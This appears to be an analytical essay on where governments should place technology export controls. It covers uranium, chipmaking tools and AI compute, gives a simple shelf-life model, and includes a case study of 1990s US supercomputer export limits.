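# Placing technology controls on inputs whose costs do not fall

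## How a technology control works and when it expires

A technology control is a government rule that limits who may obtain a good, service or piece of information because of what the holder could do with it. Governments have used such rules to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, keep computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union and, in the past decade, keep advanced chips from China. Every control has a denied party, which is the state, firm or group the rule is meant to stop or slow, and a control point, which is the item the rule restricts.

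Choosing which input to control is hard because a dangerous capability depends on many inputs and no government can monitor them all. Some argue that governments should restrict whichever input stays scarce and expensive, and worry less about the rest. This assumes that restrictions on such an input last much longer than restrictions on one that gets cheaper every year.

### The chain behind a capability

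Every finished product depends on a chain of production that starts with knowledge, such as theory and designs, and runs through materials, the tools that work them, the components those tools make, and the skilled people who operate the tools. For a nuclear weapon, the chain includes physics, uranium, enrichment machines, shaped explosives and engineers. Many of these inputs also have harmless uses, and such items are called "dual-use". For example, Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that certain pressure gauges can monitor a uranium enrichment plant and do a similar job in other industries.

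American export law classifies a product separately from the inputs used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods, keeps a list of restricted items in ten subject categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, each category has the same five groups: equipment and components, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology. The code 3A001, for example, refers to an item in the electronics category (3) and the equipment and components group (A). The machine for making that item would fall under 3B and the know-how under 3E, so officials can restrict one without restricting the others.

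The legal text reproduced in *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), defines "technology" narrowly as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, whether it is in a blueprint or a conversation. The rules therefore apply to people too. An engineer who shows controlled know-how to a foreign national may need a licence even if nothing crosses a border, as BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains. Scientific knowledge is largely open by law. Research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) has a similar exemption for basic science and anything in the public domain.

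Some links also involve far fewer states than others. In 2016, Acton estimated that about 110 states had some ability to make the non-nuclear components of nuclear facilities. Only fourteen ran enrichment plants.

### Kinds of restriction

The bluntest method is secrecy, in which whoever has the knowledge refuses to share it. Between 1946 and 1954 the United States applied it to all its nuclear technology, a strategy that Acton calls "develop and deny". Secrecy takes few resources at the start, but nobody can take back a secret once it is out, and secrecy does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently.

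An export licence controls sales by requiring the seller to get government permission before shipping a listed item abroad. The government can refuse the sale or approve it for a named user. A refusal achieves little if a firm in another country will fill the order, so exporting countries have tried to coordinate. The main Cold War attempt was CoCom, which ran from 1949 to 1994. Through this committee, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

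Safeguards, by contrast, let a state have the sensitive item provided that inspectors can check what it does with it. The best-known system is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and covers 192 states, according to Madden in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. It relies mainly on bookkeeping. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product and the waste, so a shortfall suggests that somebody has diverted material. Inspectors can measure only a sample, and measurements have errors, so their assurance is statistical. Acton repeats the usual comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks, since inspectors cannot physically stop a state that decides to build a bomb. The IAEA describes its aim as deterring misuse by detecting it early.

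A reporting threshold determines who must report, based on how much of an input they hold. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes one such rule, which lets states with very little nuclear material suspend part of their safeguards duties. This spares small holders and lets inspectors spend their time where the material is. But someone has to choose the threshold, and it stays right only while the required amount (how much of an input one unit of the capability needs) stays the same. Even for nuclear weapons, the required amount is disputed. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Some experts think a fairly unsophisticated first-time builder could make one with less.

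### Delay and denial

A control can aim at denial, so that the target never gets the capability, or at delay, so that the target gets it later and pays more for it. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, points out that governments have wanted both, and that some have wanted only a short delay to bring a country to the bargaining table. Whether a control has succeeded therefore depends on what the government wanted from it.

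CoCom, for example, failed as denial, since the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. The case that it worked as delay is stronger. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was hardly a neutral judge, but the more serious problem is that it is difficult to tell how much of the lead the controls produced. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom and its lessons for controls on China, Soviet industry was bad at absorbing the Western technology it did obtain. The Soviets would probably have trailed even without the controls.

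Most specialists now defend controls as a way to delay adversaries. William Reinsch, a trade expert, wrote in CNAS's *Trade Controls are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020) that keeping an adversary from everything it needs was hopeless. He thought a realistic aim was to make the adversary take ten years instead of five and pay ten times its budget, and to use the extra time to move ahead. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) similarly concludes that the chip restrictions can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

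### A simple model of shelf life

A control meant to cause delay can be judged by its shelf life, which is the time from the start of the restriction until the denied party can get the capability anyway. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of it.

Suppose the capability costs C today, and the denied party can spend only B. Each year the cost falls by a fraction d and the budget grows by a fraction g. After t years the cost is C(1 − d)^t and the budget is B(1 + g)^t. The control expires when the two meet. Setting them equal and solving for the time gives

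T = ln(C/B) / ln((1 + g)/(1 − d))

where T is the shelf life in years and ln is the natural logarithm.

If a capability costs 100 times what the denied party can spend, C/B = 100 and the numerator is about 4.6. If the cost halves every year and the budget stays flat (d = 50%, g = 0), the denominator is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the control lasts 6.6 years. If the cost stays flat and the budget grows by 10% a year (d = 0, g = 10%), the denominator is about 0.095 and the control lasts about 48 years. If neither changes, the denominator is zero and the control never expires.

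A flat cost can therefore make a control last two generations instead of less than a decade. It also matters more than a high starting cost, because raising the cost tenfold achieves little if it then falls quickly. A control with Reinsch's tenfold cost (C/B = 10) lasts 3.3 years if the cost halves annually, and 24 years if the cost is flat and the budget grows by 10% a year.

Even a control that lasts 48 years expires, because a denied party that grows richer will eventually be able to afford an input whose cost is flat. A denied party can also catch up by becoming more skilled. C is the cost to the denied party, not the world market price, so a country that learns by doing can lower its own cost while everyone else's stays the same. If practice cuts that cost by 10% a year and the country's budget doesn't grow, the hundredfold gap closes in about 44 years.

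*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of getting an AI model to reach a given benchmark score dropped 13-fold a year, and compares that pace with older technologies. The table puts these comparisons into the formula, with C/B = 100 and a flat budget. It treats "four times faster" as a ratio of compound rates, because simply dividing the 13-fold figure would imply that batteries had not become cheaper at all.

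| Technology | Approximate fall in price per year | Shelf life of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 1.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 7 years |
| Computing power | 35% | 11 years |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 32 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% | 97 years |

The AI row covers the use of a model that somebody else has already built. Training a model is a separate cost, which has also fallen quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of roughly 73% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap would close in three and a half years. The cost fell because a dollar bought more computation and because better methods needed less computation for the same result. Either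 change is enough to lower C, so the cost of a capability can fall even if the price of an input stays steady.

Pilz and colleagues also separate two consequences of falling cost. Poorer actors gain access to a capability that only rich ones had, and the rich ones can do more with the same money. The leader may therefore stay ahead after the control on an older capability has expired. This helps in a commercial or military race, where the lead itself is valuable, but it helps less if the older capability is dangerous in its own right, as a crude nuclear weapon is.

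### What the formula leaves out

Some denied parties steal the technology, smuggle it or find a seller willing to break the rules, but the formula assumes that they wait until they can afford it. Acton notes that the enrichment plants of Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators traced them to milling machinery that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom rules. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

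Sometimes a third party gives the capability away, so nobody needs to steal it. Some AI developers, for example, publish their models for anyone to download. The best downloadable models that run on a home graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

The denied party may also reach the same end by a route that does not need the restricted input, in which case the input's cost hardly matters. But these alternatives can fail. The United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on enriching uranium with lasers before the company in charge abandoned the programme in 1999.

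Politics can also end a control while the cost is still high. President Eisenhower announced in 1953 that the United States would share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Acton attributes the reversal much more to Cold War strategy than to any rethinking of the risks. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, regained access to civilian nuclear trade through an agreement with the United States in 2008. In Iran, inspection lapsed amid war, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted that the IAEA had stopped its verification work there after 28 February 2026.

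Most of these omissions make the formula too optimistic about how long a control will last. The Soviet case shows the opposite error, since a country can obtain a technology and still gain little from it. B is also uncertain, because it is what a government chooses to spend, and a frightened government can double it in a single budget. The dates the formula produces therefore deserve little trust, and it is best used to compare control points under the same assumptions.

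### Three pairs of examples

Nuclear weapons, advanced chips and leading AI models each involve one item that is hard to produce and another that is easy to copy or hide. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), which takes an industrial plant to produce, but one person can copy a weapon design. Advanced chips are made with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Very few firms can build these machines, while the chips are small, numerous and easy to hide in a shipment. A leading AI model requires a very large training run on many chips working together, but its architecture, the mathematical layout of the model, fits in a published paper.

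Each pair compares an item that stays expensive and hard to copy with one from the same chain that is easy to copy or gets cheaper. This comparison is fairer than one between, say, centrifuges and encryption software, because both items contribute to the same capability and are often denied to the same parties. If the control on the first item lasted longer, the item's own properties are a likelier explanation than the wealth or determination of whoever wanted it. The AI pair fits least well because the largest training runs are expensive, but the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so perhaps only the newest and largest runs belong in the first category.

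## The argument for controlling the bottleneck

Four groups have published versions of the advice to restrict whichever input stays scarce. They wrote about atomic energy in 1946, military technology in 1976, computer chips in 2020 and AI in 2024. Each looked for a bottleneck, meaning an input without which nobody can get the capability at a bearable cost. They disagreed about what the bottleneck would be (the 1976 group thought it was mostly a skill), but their reasoning has enough in common to set out as one argument with five premises.

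### A material with no substitute

In March 1946 the US State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for putting atomic energy under international control. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson wrote it with a board of consultants, many of them scientists, under David Lilienthal. The report argued that control was feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If atomic energy could soon come from clay or iron, it said, the problem would be "vastly more difficult".

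The claim came from physics. Atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones join (fusion) or very heavy ones split (fission). Fusion powers the sun, but the authors doubted that anyone would reproduce it on earth in the foreseeable future. Fission is useful only if it sustains itself, with neutrons from one split nucleus splitting others. Uranium was the only substance found in nature in any quantity that could sustain such a chain reaction. Thorium could not sustain one alone, but a state that already had a fair amount of uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material, so the authors wanted to control both.

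The United States disproved the claim about fusion within seven years by setting off a fusion explosion in 1952. But a fission bomb had to produce the heat, so the claim about uranium still held.

Geology also seemed to help. Uranium is widespread, but rich deposits were thought to be rare, which would limit the areas anyone had to watch. The United States and Britain had already tried to corner the supply during the war.

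*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine and every plant that made bomb material, rather than leaving the mines in national hands and sending inspectors. A mine run by anyone else would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and it is much easier to spot a forbidden operation than to prove that someone is misusing a lawful one. The report also argued that a secret programme running from mine to bomb would involve too many conspicuous steps to hide. The Authority could leave a deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to audit.

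*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sought arrangements with a "reasonable prospect of validity for the next decade or two", not permanent ones. It wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research so that the Authority would be the first to know if another material would work in a bomb. The report said that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed". For example, it proposed letting countries use "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which it considered unsuitable for bombs, but it admitted that better methods might one day make them usable in bombs.

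The plan was never tried. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union made a very different proposal five days later. Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan* (1972) that the negotiators reported a stalemate in 1948 and stopped talking in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Skill and keystone equipment

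Thirty years later the Pentagon wanted to know which technologies it most needed to keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. The Defense Science Board answered in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most and finished products much less.

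Bucy's group was mainly concerned with what is now called tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The group described it as hard to earn and unlikely to reach anyone by accident. A receiving country could learn it if a supplier taught it, typically over several years of asking questions, trying out the answers and asking again. Because the group saw this know-how as the input that was hard to obtain, its view is closer to the 1946 argument than it seems if one assumes that knowledge leaks easily.

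The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. All four subcommittees gave the highest marks to turnkey factories (complete plants delivered ready to run), joint ventures, and licences with extensive teaching. They gave the lowest marks to trade exhibits, sales literature, and the sale of products without maintenance data. They thought that taking a product apart rarely showed anyone how to manufacture it.

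Equipment came second. The task force called a machine "keystone" equipment if it completed a production line and let the rest of the line run at full capacity. A machine's importance therefore depends on the other machines on the line. If all the others are general-purpose and easy to buy, access to the one special machine determines whether a country can make the product.

Bucy's group also had a practical reason for wanting narrower controls. The government office that licensed exports was receiving more than 200 applications a day, and it seemed to give a routine product sale as much attention as the sale of a factory. The group wanted officials to approve most products quickly and concentrate on the few deals that transferred manufacturing ability. This advice also suited the executives on the task force, because their companies sold products.

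They expected controls only to buy time, as the 1946 report had. In their view, if two countries were improving the same technology step by step, the gap would narrow with or without controls, but if the United States had made a sudden advance, it should withhold every key element of it. They also found that controls worked best on rapidly changing technologies, which is in tension with a preference for inputs whose cost stays flat. They probably judged a control by how well it preserved the American lead, and in a fast-moving field whatever the Soviet Union obtained late would already be out of date. That reasoning does not apply to a capability that is dangerous even when it is old.

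Congress put much of this into law in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It told the Secretary of Defense to publish a first list of "militarily critical technologies" by 1 October 1980. The list was to emphasise three categories, which Congress took almost word for word from the task force: arrays of design and manufacturing know-how; keystone equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing; and goods that came with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them. An item qualified only if the controlled countries lacked it and would gain a significant military advance from it. Like the task force, Congress distrusted buyers' promises, and it barred officials from assuming they could devise effective safeguards against military use.

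The new list was supposed to narrow the controls, but it was added to the existing list, and the Pentagon does not seem to have become much more selective. In *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, an account of a 1987 National Academy of Sciences study, panel consultant Steve Gould says the members thought it was impractical to control much of what the Defense Department was trying to control.

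### Machines that few firms can build

The case for restricting chipmaking tools relies more directly on cost. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the companies that could make each generation of chips, or planned to. The industry labels generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. They found 94 companies at 180 nanometres or below, a level that reached mass production in 1999, but only three at 5 nanometres, the newest generation in 2020. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion at that time.

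The supply of tools was even more concentrated. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China had about 2%. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines for EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. This is a chokepoint, a bottleneck with so few suppliers that they can withhold it. Khan and Flynn thought China had little chance of building its own tool industry in the foreseeable future, because it lacked experienced engineers and the leading firms had too long a head start. China's national chip fund had also spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017, compared with $8.3 billion on factories.

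Khan and Flynn proposed that the three countries stop selling China lithography machines capable of 45 nanometres or below, but continue selling it finished chips for civilian use. If Chinese buyers could not import chips, they would have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and the controls would finance the industry they were meant to hold back. Khan and Flynn estimated that a ban on tools alone would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2% as its existing machines wore out. The estimate assumes that Chinese firms could not keep those machines running by themselves.

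*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, Khan's research centre at Georgetown University, also limits its claim to the present, describing the chokepoints as inputs that only the United States and its allies could supply "for now".

The United States followed only part of this advice. From 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips as well as chipmaking tools, which gave Chinese chipmakers some of the protected market that Khan and Flynn had hoped to deny them. The tool controls were also incomplete. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that allied firms could still sell China some older lithography machines, along with components for building new ones. Ball nevertheless thought the tools might matter even more than the chips.

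### Compute compared with data and algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms (including the model's architecture), skilled people and computing power, or "compute". It rates each input, and the finished model, on how easily an outsider can notice it (detectability), how easily its holder can keep others from using it (excludability), how easily anyone can measure it (quantifiability) and how few suppliers it has.

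| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasons for the highest and lowest are clear. A cluster of 20,000 leading AI chips drew more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only one customer can use a chip at a time. A published algorithm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

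They also compare compute with uranium but admit that the match is loose. A chip processes data, so it resembles an enrichment machine more than ore. A bigger difference is that every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a trained model can be copied any number of times by its developer or by a thief. A control on training therefore has to work before the model exists, and one leaked copy can undo it.

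The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers had to keep spending more to stay at the frontier. Matching an existing model, however, takes less compute every year. Sastry and colleagues expected both trends to continue, which means a control on compute would still cover the newest models but gradually stop covering older ones. It could miss some specialised models from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.

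### The five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capability needs the input.
2. The input stays costly for a newcomer to make.
3. The required amount does not shrink.
4. Governments can find the input and withhold it.
5. Withholding it does not quickly call up a replacement.

If all five hold, a control on this input should last longer than a control on the designs or the finished product.

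| Source | Input | Premise it relied on most | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | Uranium | 1, necessity | A decade or two |
| Defense Science Board | Know-how and keystone equipment | 2, cost to a newcomer | Some lead time, which is easily lost |
| Khan and Flynn | Chipmaking equipment | 2, cost to a newcomer | The "foreseeable future" |
| Sastry and colleagues | Compute | 4, finding and withholding | Weaker every year |

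Khan and Flynn took the fifth premise more seriously than the others did, because they wanted chip sales to China to continue so that China would have less reason to develop replacements. No one relied on the third premise. The 1946 report took the quantity of material in a bomb more or less as given, and Sastry and colleagues accept that the premise is false for any fixed level of AI performance.

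The second and third premises should not be merged into a general claim that the bottleneck is expensive, because either can be false while the other is true. The total the denied party must spend on an input is the amount required multiplied by the unit cost. If the unit cost falls by 30% a year and the required amount stays the same, a hundredfold gap closes in about 13 years. If both fall by 30% a year, the total falls by 51% a year and the gap closes in about six and a half years.

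The first and fifth premises are also separate claims, though they can look like one. The first is about the routes to a capability that exist when the control begins, while the fifth is about what the denied party does next. Vigorous enforcement under the fourth premise may therefore weaken the fifth, because it gives that party a reason to pay for research it would otherwise have skipped. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that the less China can buy, the more reason it has to build a separate chip industry.

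An argument with five premises can easily fail even when each one looks safe. If each premise has a 90% chance of holding for ten years, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. The real odds may be somewhat better because the premises can fail together. For example, a new material could both make the input unnecessary and replace it.

But the conclusion is only comparative, so it can hold despite some of these failures. Controls on an eroding bottleneck may still last longer than controls on designs or products. A weapon design costs almost nothing to copy once it is out, and nobody can count the copies, so a control on it fails both the second and fourth premises. To refute the argument, a critic would need to show that controls on designs or products have lasted as long as controls on the bottlenecks behind them, or that the difference was too small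 to justify the effort.

How much a control inconveniences ordinary users depends on the input. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so a monopoly would have inconvenienced hardly anyone, but chips are used in all kinds of products. Sastry and colleagues reply that the kind used in AI data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a government could restrict those and leave the rest alone. That works only while ordinary chips are poor substitutes, which is the fifth premise.

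### Why past controls are weak evidence

Supporters of the argument point to cases where controlling a bottleneck worked. Khan and Flynn cite Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory when the United States restricted sales to it in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff and the factory stopped production. The case shows that controlling a chokepoint can work quickly, but one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Failures are also harder to notice, because controls that still work stay in the news and on the official lists, while people easily forget controls that failed decades ago and the confidence they once had in them.

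Governments also tend to place controls where supply is already tight. Under the 1979 Act, the president could not normally restrict goods that were freely available abroad in comparable quality and significant quantities, and officials had to keep checking whether foreign suppliers had appeared. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, similarly recommended lifting semiconductor controls once the controlling countries were no longer the only source. Both rules are sensible, but they make controls look more effective than they were. Suppose officials restrict twenty items, foreign firms start selling ten of them within five years, and the officials drop those ten as the law requires. An analyst who looks at the list a year later finds ten restricted items, all still hard for the denied party to get, and concludes that such controls nearly always hold, even though half of the original twenty failed.

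The actual list may have had the opposite fault. Gould complained that the Defense Department had "sat on" the process for releasing items the Soviet Union could already get, and keeping such items on the list makes controls look worse than they are. It isn't clear which bias was larger.

A good bottleneck usually has several advantages at once, which makes it hard to tell why a control on it works. EUV machines are extremely difficult to make, but they also come from a single company in a country allied with the United States, and Washington pressed that country hard to withhold them. If the restriction lasts, the reason may be the cost of making the machines or the alliance. An equally expensive machine made by a neutral country might have reached China long ago, but officials would probably never have tried to restrict it, so it would not appear in any list of failed controls.

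No one can observe what the denied party would have done without the control. The Defense Department tried to estimate this in the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, its studies estimated that free access to the restricted technology would save the Soviet armed forces $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. The National Academy of Sciences panel put the cost of the controls to the United States at $9 billion a year or more, which falls within that range. Whether the controls were worth having therefore depends on the department's assumption that every dollar the Soviet Union saved would cost the United States nearly fifteen. The department was also judging a policy it helped to run, and the money the Soviet Union would have saved is a poor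 measure of how many years the controls delayed it.

A fair comparison would start with a list of supposed bottlenecks written before the outcome was known, such as the one Congress ordered for October 1980. A researcher could find out when the Soviet Union was first able to make or buy each item on the list, including those that officials later dropped. Comparing these dates with the dates for equally hard-to-make inputs that no government restricted would show how much delay the controls had added. To test the advice about where to put a control, the researcher would have to compare restricted inputs that were hard to make with restricted ones that were easy to copy.

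Someone would also have to decide what counts as getting an item. In 2020 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make a small number of 14-nanometre chips with heavy subsidies. A control meant to keep China from making any would have failed, but one meant to keep it from making many may have succeeded. A restriction that still holds after seven years should be counted as having a shelf life of at least seven years, because leaving it out of the sample would make controls look too weak and treating it as permanent would make them look too strong.

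The data may not be good enough for much of this analysis. The National Academies found that the categories on the American control list did not match those in the export statistics, so an analyst could not trace what happened to sales of a restricted item. There are also few cases, and they differ in country, decade and alliance. Comparing pairs of inputs from the same chain avoids some of those differences, but it cannot show what would have happened without any control.

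## Whether an input can be withheld: supercomputers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers while ordinary ones were rapidly catching up, so the case is a useful comparison for controls on inputs that stay expensive. It also produced a method for testing the fourth premise, that governments can find an input and withhold it.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart developed the method in *Building on the Basics* (1995) in about three months. They did so for the Commerce and Defense departments, which needed to decide how powerful a computer had to be before they restricted it. Their central idea was controllability, or how far officials and manufacturers can detect, count and withhold an item in practice. They treated controllability as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much trouble and expense a government will tolerate.

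### What makes a computer hard to withhold

A Cold War supercomputer was easy to track. It cost tens of millions of dollars, needed special cooling and power, and came from a company that made few of them and sent its own engineers to install them. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a restricted country had secretly obtained and used one. Personal computers were hard to track because factories around the world made millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the first wave, including the IBM PC-XT.

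For the machines in between, Goodman and colleagues looked at several traits, most of which follow from price. They drew an important boundary at about $500,000, because many university and corporate departments could approve a purchase below that. More buyers meant more machines to track, and companies' estimates of how many they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Cheaper machines also went through dealers, so no single company tracked a computer from the factory to its user. Within two or three years the first owners began selling their old machines, and the manufacturer might not know who had bought them. Small machines were also easier to move and didn't need a special room.

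Easy upgrades were a newer problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine below the limit and add processors later without telling the company.

Foreign makers mattered because American rules could not control a computer that a restricted country built for itself. India bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, but the conditions of sale kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machines from Western chips that anyone could buy. But by 1995, Western workstations with several processors were more powerful than nearly everything that India, China and Russia had built, so the most powerful computers a restricted country could easily get were now Western products.

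The export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from the hardware without running a program. To find the lowest enforceable limit, Goodman and colleagues identified the most powerful machines that were already too hard to track. They chose large workstations from Silicon Graphics and Cray, and assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after it first shipped. This gave a floor of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected this floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

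The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study offered no empirical evidence that these machines were uncontrollable and never calculated what it would cost to control them. GAO also found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and that restricted countries could not readily buy comparable machines elsewhere without restrictions. When GAO asked government agencies for cases of illegal upgrading, they had none to offer.

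The auditors were right that the cut-offs were vague, since a limit based on 200 machines could be very different from one based on several thousand. But some of their own findings support the study. Manufacturers had listed resellers as the final users of computers, and exporters had illegally sent 17 machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO mostly asked whether China could buy an equivalent computer from someone else, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could keep track of the American ones. The answers can differ because a country with a near-monopoly on a product may still be unable to control where it goes.

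### Whether anyone needs the machines above the floor

An enforceable limit on computing power is pointless if every important task can be done with less. The second half of the test therefore requires that some application important to national security still needs a computer above the floor. A hostile country must also have the skill to use such a computer.

Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked what was the least powerful computer that could do each job. One group of applications, including the processing of radar images and the design of acoustic sensors, needed about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including weather forecasting for military operations, started at about 10,000. A limit between the floor and 7,000 therefore still made sense in 1995.

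Many of the original reasons for the controls had already disappeared. A country could design a first nuclear weapon with computers available everywhere and do significant code-breaking on networks of workstations. About two-thirds of the weapons research and development programmes that the study examined could be carried out on computers too widely available to control. The performance level below which controls could not work was also rising, while better software was reducing the computing needed for a given task.

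This evidence showed only what American engineers needed, and Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with poor computers might find more efficient methods. They lacked the data to assess what China or Russia could do with a particular machine, which GAO considered a major failing because the government had asked for that assessment.

### The limits from 1991 to 2002

The United States and Japan first agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports in 1984. They adopted a limit in MTOPS in 1991, which the United States then raised repeatedly. The figures below come from Goodman and colleagues, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The first two figures defined a supercomputer for all buyers, with stricter conditions for riskier countries. The later figures are the levels above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and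 Russia.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in about ten and a half years, doubling every 13 months. Starting from the 1994 figure instead gives a doubling every 14 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the low starting point.

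The fastest computers improved at nearly the same rate. In June 1995, roughly half the machines on the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful computers, were above the Stanford group's floor, so the middle of the list was at about 4,500 MTOPS. In June 2006, the machines ranked around 225th had a peak speed of about 4 teraflops, or 4 trillion arithmetic operations per second. One MTOPS is roughly a million operations per second, so speed increased about 900-fold in 11 years, doubling every 13 to 14 months. The units do not match exactly, but the limit clearly followed the market.

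At that pace, a computer 100 times as powerful as the limit would become freely exportable in about seven years. Controls on any given level of computing were therefore bound to be short-lived.

### How clusters defeated the measure

The limit applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could connect many small computers into a cluster and have them share a task. Goodman and colleagues had noted in 1995 that nobody could control clusters of ordinary workstations, since every part was on open sale and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. There was also no approved way to calculate a cluster's MTOPS.

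By 2000 the fastest mass-market processor had a rating of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so twenty of them had a combined rating of about 70,000, ignoring the losses from connecting them. According to GAO, engineers had already built clusters of about that power from readily available parts when the government set its limit at 28,000. One research centre in India, a country on the restricted list, had its own cluster. A limit of 70,000 would not have worked either, because a buyer could always exceed it by adding more machines.

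However, a cluster was often a poor substitute for a supercomputer. Its processors had to exchange data over a network, and in 1995 these networks were typically 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. This mattered a great deal for weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation keeps needing results from the others, but hardly at all for tasks that could be split into independent pieces, such as analysing many images. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling by hand. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Clusters therefore made the MTOPS limit meaningless before they could give restricted countries everything it was meant to deny them.

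MTOPS was also a poor measure of single computers. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

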